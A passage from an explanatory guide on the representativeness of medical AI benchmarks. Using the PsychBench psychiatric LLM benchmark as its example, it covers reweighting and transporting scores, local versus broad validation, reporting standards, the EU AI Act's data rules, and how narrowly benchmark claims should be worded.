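Correcting one imbalance can also worsen another. Two thirds of PsychBench's recorded Han patients come from the first hospital, presumably Beijing, so giving Han patients more weight also gives that hospital more. Its share of the score would rise from 50% to 63%, with Dali making up the rest. The score would match China's ethnic mix but depend even more on one leading hospital in the capital.

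Developers can weight for several features at once. If they know only the population shares for each feature separately, they can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match the ethnic shares, then the regional shares, and repeats until both fit. Raking works well when most combinations of features appear in the sample, but PsychBench has no recorded Bai patients outside Dali and no recorded Manchu patients outside the first hospital.

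### When a weighted score is trustworthy

A weighted score is a good estimate only if developers know each group's share of the target population, the sample includes patients from every group, and those patients resemble the others in their group.

As noted earlier, the shares should be those of patients, not residents. With two groups, the error from using the wrong share is easy to calculate:

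error in the weighted score = gap between the groups × error in the share.

In the invented case, the gap is 10 points. If minorities were actually 5% of inpatients, the correct score would be 59.5, and if they were 15%, it would be 58.5, so using the census share would cause little error. Severity could matter far more, since in the earlier example of a ward and a clinic, a different share of severe cases changed a model's average by 18 points. Developers who can obtain only a few population figures should start with the features that have both a large gap in scores and a large difference in shares.

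It is harder to know whether the sampled patients resemble the rest of their group. Suppose Han patients score 60 in the benchmark's hospitals but would average 55 across the country, because records elsewhere are less complete. The true national score would be 54.6. The plain average of 55.8 would then be closer to the truth than the weighted estimate of 59.1, but only by luck. Developers couldn't detect this from the benchmark's own data and would need cases from other hospitals.

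Finally, weighting cannot make up for missing patients. PsychBench lists no Zhuang, Uyghur or Miao patients separately, though its ten "Other" patients may include some. These three groups made up about 3% of China's population in the 2020 census. If a model averaged 59.1 for everyone else, scoring 0 or 100 on all three groups would bring the national average to only 57.3 or 60.3. Their absence therefore has little effect on the national average, but it leaves their own scores unknown. A developer who uses results from Bai patients to estimate a score for Zhuang patients is assuming that the model performs equally well on both groups, which is something a test should check.

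### Carrying a score to a new population

Weighting by a few groups is a simple case of a more general method. A hospital may have thousands of records but no expert diagnoses, while a benchmark has expert diagnoses for different patients. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows how to combine the two to estimate how well a model would perform on the hospital's patients.

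A feature is called a prediction error modifier if the model's average error varies with it. In the study of six Chinese centres, age was such a feature for GPT-4.0, which was less accurate for adolescents than for adults. If the feature is distributed differently in a new population, the old score is probably wrong there, even if the disorder looks the same in both places.

The method has three steps:

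1. Pool the benchmark cases with a random sample of records from the new population.
2. Estimate, from each case's features, the odds that such a case comes from the new population and not from the benchmark.
3. Multiply each benchmark case's mark by these odds, add the results, and divide by the number of records from the new population.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 adolescents and 80 adults, and a model scores 45 on the adolescents and 65 on the adults, an average of 61. A hospital supplies 200 records, half of them from adolescents. The odds are 100/20 = 5 for an adolescent and 100/80 = 1.25 for an adult, so the estimated score at the hospital is

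(20 × 5 × 45 + 80 × 1.25 × 65) / 200 = 55.

With age alone, this is the same as multiplying each group's score by its share. The method is more useful with many features, because a regression can estimate the odds even when few patients share the same combination. Steingrimsson and colleagues work mainly with squared errors, but the method extends to other measures that average over cases, such as PsychBench's diagnosis marks. It can measure a bad model's performance as well as a good one's.

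Reweighting benchmark results to estimate a score for a new population requires two conditions. Every kind of patient in the new population must have some chance of appearing in the benchmark, and patients with the same features must have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. In psychiatry, the second condition means that two hospitals' reference diagnoses for similar patients should not differ systematically. If clinicians at one hospital diagnose psychotic depression as schizophrenia and those at the other do not, reweighting by age or symptoms will not fix the estimate.

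PsychBench is unlikely to meet either condition. It has no outpatients, so applying its scores to an outpatient clinic requires assuming that the setting makes no difference. The first hospital's cases also appear to follow quotas of 20 patients per diagnosis. If manic episodes are more common in the benchmark than on the ward, a record that could fit either a manic episode or bipolar disorder is more likely to be labelled a manic episode in the benchmark than on the ward. Selecting patients by diagnosis therefore changes the relationship that must stay constant for the method to work.

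Differences between patients may explain only part of a model's fall in performance on new data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 heart disease models on new data. The median c-statistic, the same measure as the AUROC, fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patients raised it to 0.68, which accounts for a third of the fall. The other two thirds had other causes, which weights based on patient characteristics would not have predicted. The new data came from clinical trials, whose patients resemble each other more than usual, so these proportions could differ elsewhere.

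### Broad tests, local tests and tests that explain

Researchers disagree about whether a test set should try to represent a large population at all.

Those who favour broad, representative samples point out that users want conclusions about people outside the study. *Representation and generalizability in clinical research* puts this view strongly, treating representation as a benchmark of scientific credibility and recommending methods such as stratified random sampling to reduce bias. With a broadly sampled test set, one study can serve many hospitals and include groups too small for any single hospital to study. However, broad sampling is expensive, and the resulting average may not fit any individual hospital.

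The case for local testing starts from that last problem. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a large hospital that builds a system to predict which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. The system works well there but fails at a rural partner hospital, because it learned to make predictions under the large hospital's programme to control antibiotic use. They argue that the large hospital should keep using it, and that requiring one system to work everywhere often produces mediocre results at many sites instead of good results at one.

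Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average c-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63, which is poor, to 0.87, which is good. The accuracy of its risk estimates varied even more. On average, the number of deaths was 0.65 times the number the model predicted, but the interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89.

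Performance also changes over time. When a British and Irish study began in 2001, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, gave patients an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. A psychiatric LLM's performance can also shift as patients and treatments change, or much more abruptly when its developer replaces the underlying model but keeps the product name.

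Youssef, Pencina and colleagues therefore want every hospital to test a model before using it and regularly afterwards (*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, 2023). They suggest running the model in "silent mode" first. The hospital records the model's answers for new patients, compares them with what clinicians find, and uses the results to adjust the model. They also argue that fairness depends on what local staff do with a model's recommendations, which a test on another hospital's records cannot show.

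Local testing also has serious drawbacks. If a psychiatrist takes as long per case as the senior psychiatrists in PsychBench's study, 200 cases take about 29 hours, and a second opinion doubles that. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in its smallest outcome category. If 10% of a hospital's patients have bipolar disorder, a test of how well a model detects it would need 1,000 to 2,000 records. A small hospital may never have enough Yi patients to estimate a separate score for them. It may also have to use its own doctors' diagnoses as reference answers, in which case a model that repeats their mistakes would be scored as correct.

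These demands are hardest to meet in places with few specialists and poor records. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving out regions with little data may perpetuate global health inequity. If each hospital has to produce its own evidence, hospitals in these regions will either go without AI systems or use them untested.

Most of the research behind the local argument is about models trained on hospital data to predict risks. It may apply less strongly to general LLMs, whose accuracy did not differ significantly between the six Chinese centres.

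A third group of researchers would rather explain why results vary than describe a population. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013), in *Why representativeness should be avoided*, argue that a representative sample is not a reasonable aim for a scientific study. They note that immunologists choose very unusual hamsters, not a representative sample, because this lets them isolate a cause. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* adds that several unrepresentative samples may reveal an effect that disappears when researchers pool everyone into one representative sample.

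For example, a model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78 on an ordinary test set, according to Van Calster and colleagues. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, falls and pain. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched them on hospital factors such as the type of scanner. Testing on matched patients showed that the model had relied heavily on clues other than the fracture, although these patients did not represent any hospital's patients.

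A psychiatric benchmark could do the same by matching Bai and Han patients at one hospital on diagnosis, age and severity, and comparing records that mention low mood with those that do not. The resulting average would not describe any real population. An unrepresentative sample can also mislead about causes. If only Bai patients who speak good Mandarin reach the hospital, a comparison there could suggest that language has no effect on the model's accuracy.

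| Approach | Question it answers best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, representative sample | How often is the model right across the country? | Many hospitals, and an average that may fit none of them |
| Repeated local tests | Does it work for this hospital's patients now? | Expert time at every hospital, and too few patients from small groups |
| Samples chosen to explain | Why does it fail for some patients? | No population average |

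The dispute is narrower than these papers' titles suggest. Rothman and colleagues accept that representative samples may be essential for opinion polls and public health. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, largely agrees with them about studies of causes, but says representativeness is critical when a study measures how often something occurs. *Applying results from clinical trials* makes the same distinction using tranexamic acid, a drug for injured patients who are bleeding. The paper says that a survey of how many patients receive the drug benefits from a representative sample, but a trial of whether it works does not need one.

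A benchmark score measures how often a model is right, so it is more like the survey than the trial. Developers who publish a score for "patients in China" therefore cannot use Rothman's argument to excuse an unrepresentative sample. They could use it to defend a benchmark that compares matched patients and reports why scores differ. PsychBench includes three contrasting hospitals and many minority patients, which would make it more useful for investigating differences than for estimating a national average, but Wang and colleagues published only the average.

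Futoma and colleagues also accept that only data from several relevant centres can show whether a model works at new institutions. It makes sense for a hospital to use a broad benchmark to choose two or three candidate models, then test those on its own patients. If one model does badly there for a particular group, a matched comparison can help explain why.

### What reporting guidance and law ask for

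Guidance for researchers mostly concerns what they should disclose. In 2024, STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published consensus recommendations that dataset creators document which groups the data include, which are missing, and how patients were assigned to groups. It also recommended that people who use the data identify groups at risk of worse results and compare performance between them. A benchmark can follow this advice without being representative, as long as its developers disclose the gaps.

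Van Calster and colleagues recommend TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, and TRIPOD-Cluster, its extension for data from several centres or studies. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the checklist to language models. Researchers who follow it describe where their evaluation data came from, including languages and countries, and give the dates of the oldest and newest texts. The dates matter because an LLM's training data may include older published cases. Wang and colleagues report that their patients were admitted after 2022, a limit they chose to avoid distortions from the COVID-19 pandemic, but they give no end date.

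The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under Article 10, the data for training, validating and testing such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act sets no minimum number of hospitals or patients. It allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic group to detect and correct bias.

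The Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date these rules would apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients, the original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed latest date was 2 December 2027. Developers should check the amended text for the date that applies to their product.

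Article 10 applies to the company that sells a system, not to researchers who publish a benchmark. But a company that tested its product on PsychBench would have to explain why the data suit the product's purpose. It would struggle to justify testing a diagnostic tool for Italian outpatient clinics on data from 300 Chinese inpatients.

In *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent UK body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, called for racial equity to be built into AI across the health service. The recommendation, published in September after a national roundtable in July, is not law. It emphasises involving patients from diverse communities early. For a benchmark, this would mean asking Bai and Yi patients what should count as a correct reading of their symptoms before anyone fixes the reference answers.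 Developers can still ask patients to comment once the scores are in, but by then they can no longer easily change the test.

### Grading the claim

Almost any sample can support a claim if developers word it narrowly enough. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* advises researchers to match their conclusions to the evidence and to the people they want the results to cover. Researchers with small, uniform samples should justify any wider claim. A sentence such as "GPT-4 can diagnose depression" needs particular care because it names no population, so readers may apply it to everyone.

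The table starts with the narrowest claim about PsychBench's diagnosis scores. Each wider claim needs more evidence.

| The score holds for | Evidence needed | Does PsychBench provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| These 300 inpatients | The cases, prompts, scoring rule and exact model version | Mostly |
| All inpatients of these three hospitals in the same period | Random selection within each hospital, or known selection rates, and weights for each hospital's admissions | No, the selection rates are unknown |
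| Each ethnic group at these hospitals | Enough patients per group, reference answers checked for each group, and separate scores with intervals | No, there are no group scores |
| Specialist psychiatric hospitals in China | A random draw of many such hospitals, and a prediction interval for a new one | No, the team chose three |
| Psychiatric inpatients in China | The same for general hospitals, and weights based on inpatient numbers | No, all three are specialist hospitals |
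| Patients in China | Outpatients and primary care patients as well, with separate scores for every ethnic group the claim names | No, all the patients are inpatients |

The narrowest claim, that GPT-4 scored 56.06% on these 300 records, needs no margin of error for sampling because it concerns only the patients tested. Rerunning the model might change the figure slightly. Any wider claim is an estimate and needs an interval that reflects how the developers chose both hospitals and patients.

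Repeating a test does not necessarily support a wider claim. Wang and colleagues defend their sample size by saying that the same experiment gave reproducible results on different samples, but they do not say where those samples came from. If they came from the same three hospitals, the repetition shows that the scores are stable there. It would support a claim about other hospitals only if the new cases came from other hospitals.

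A claim about ethnic groups needs a separate result for each group, even if the average is precise. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection*, a review of systems that detect mental illness from several kinds of data, recommends that researchers test results across demographic groups and describe the community their data came from. It also cites a warning against claiming too early that results generalise when the data lack diversity or clinical validation.

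Qualifications belong next to the claim. PsychBench claims broad representation in its abstract but warns only near the end of its discussion that the results may not apply outside China. The abstract could instead have described "300 inpatients of specialist hospitals in Beijing, Wuhu and Dali, including at least 85 from ethnic minorities". This is barely longer, and hospital directors could see at once whether the patients resemble their own.

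If the invented scores of 60 and 50 came from a random sample of inpatients at many randomly chosen hospitals of every type, the developers could write, "We estimate that the model would score 59 for psychiatric inpatients in China, 60 for Han patients and 50 for minority patients as a whole." They would add an interval for each figure, the dates of the records, the source of the weights, and a list of the ethnic groups with too few patients for a separate score. To make the claim about psychiatric patients in general, they would have to test the model on outpatients too.
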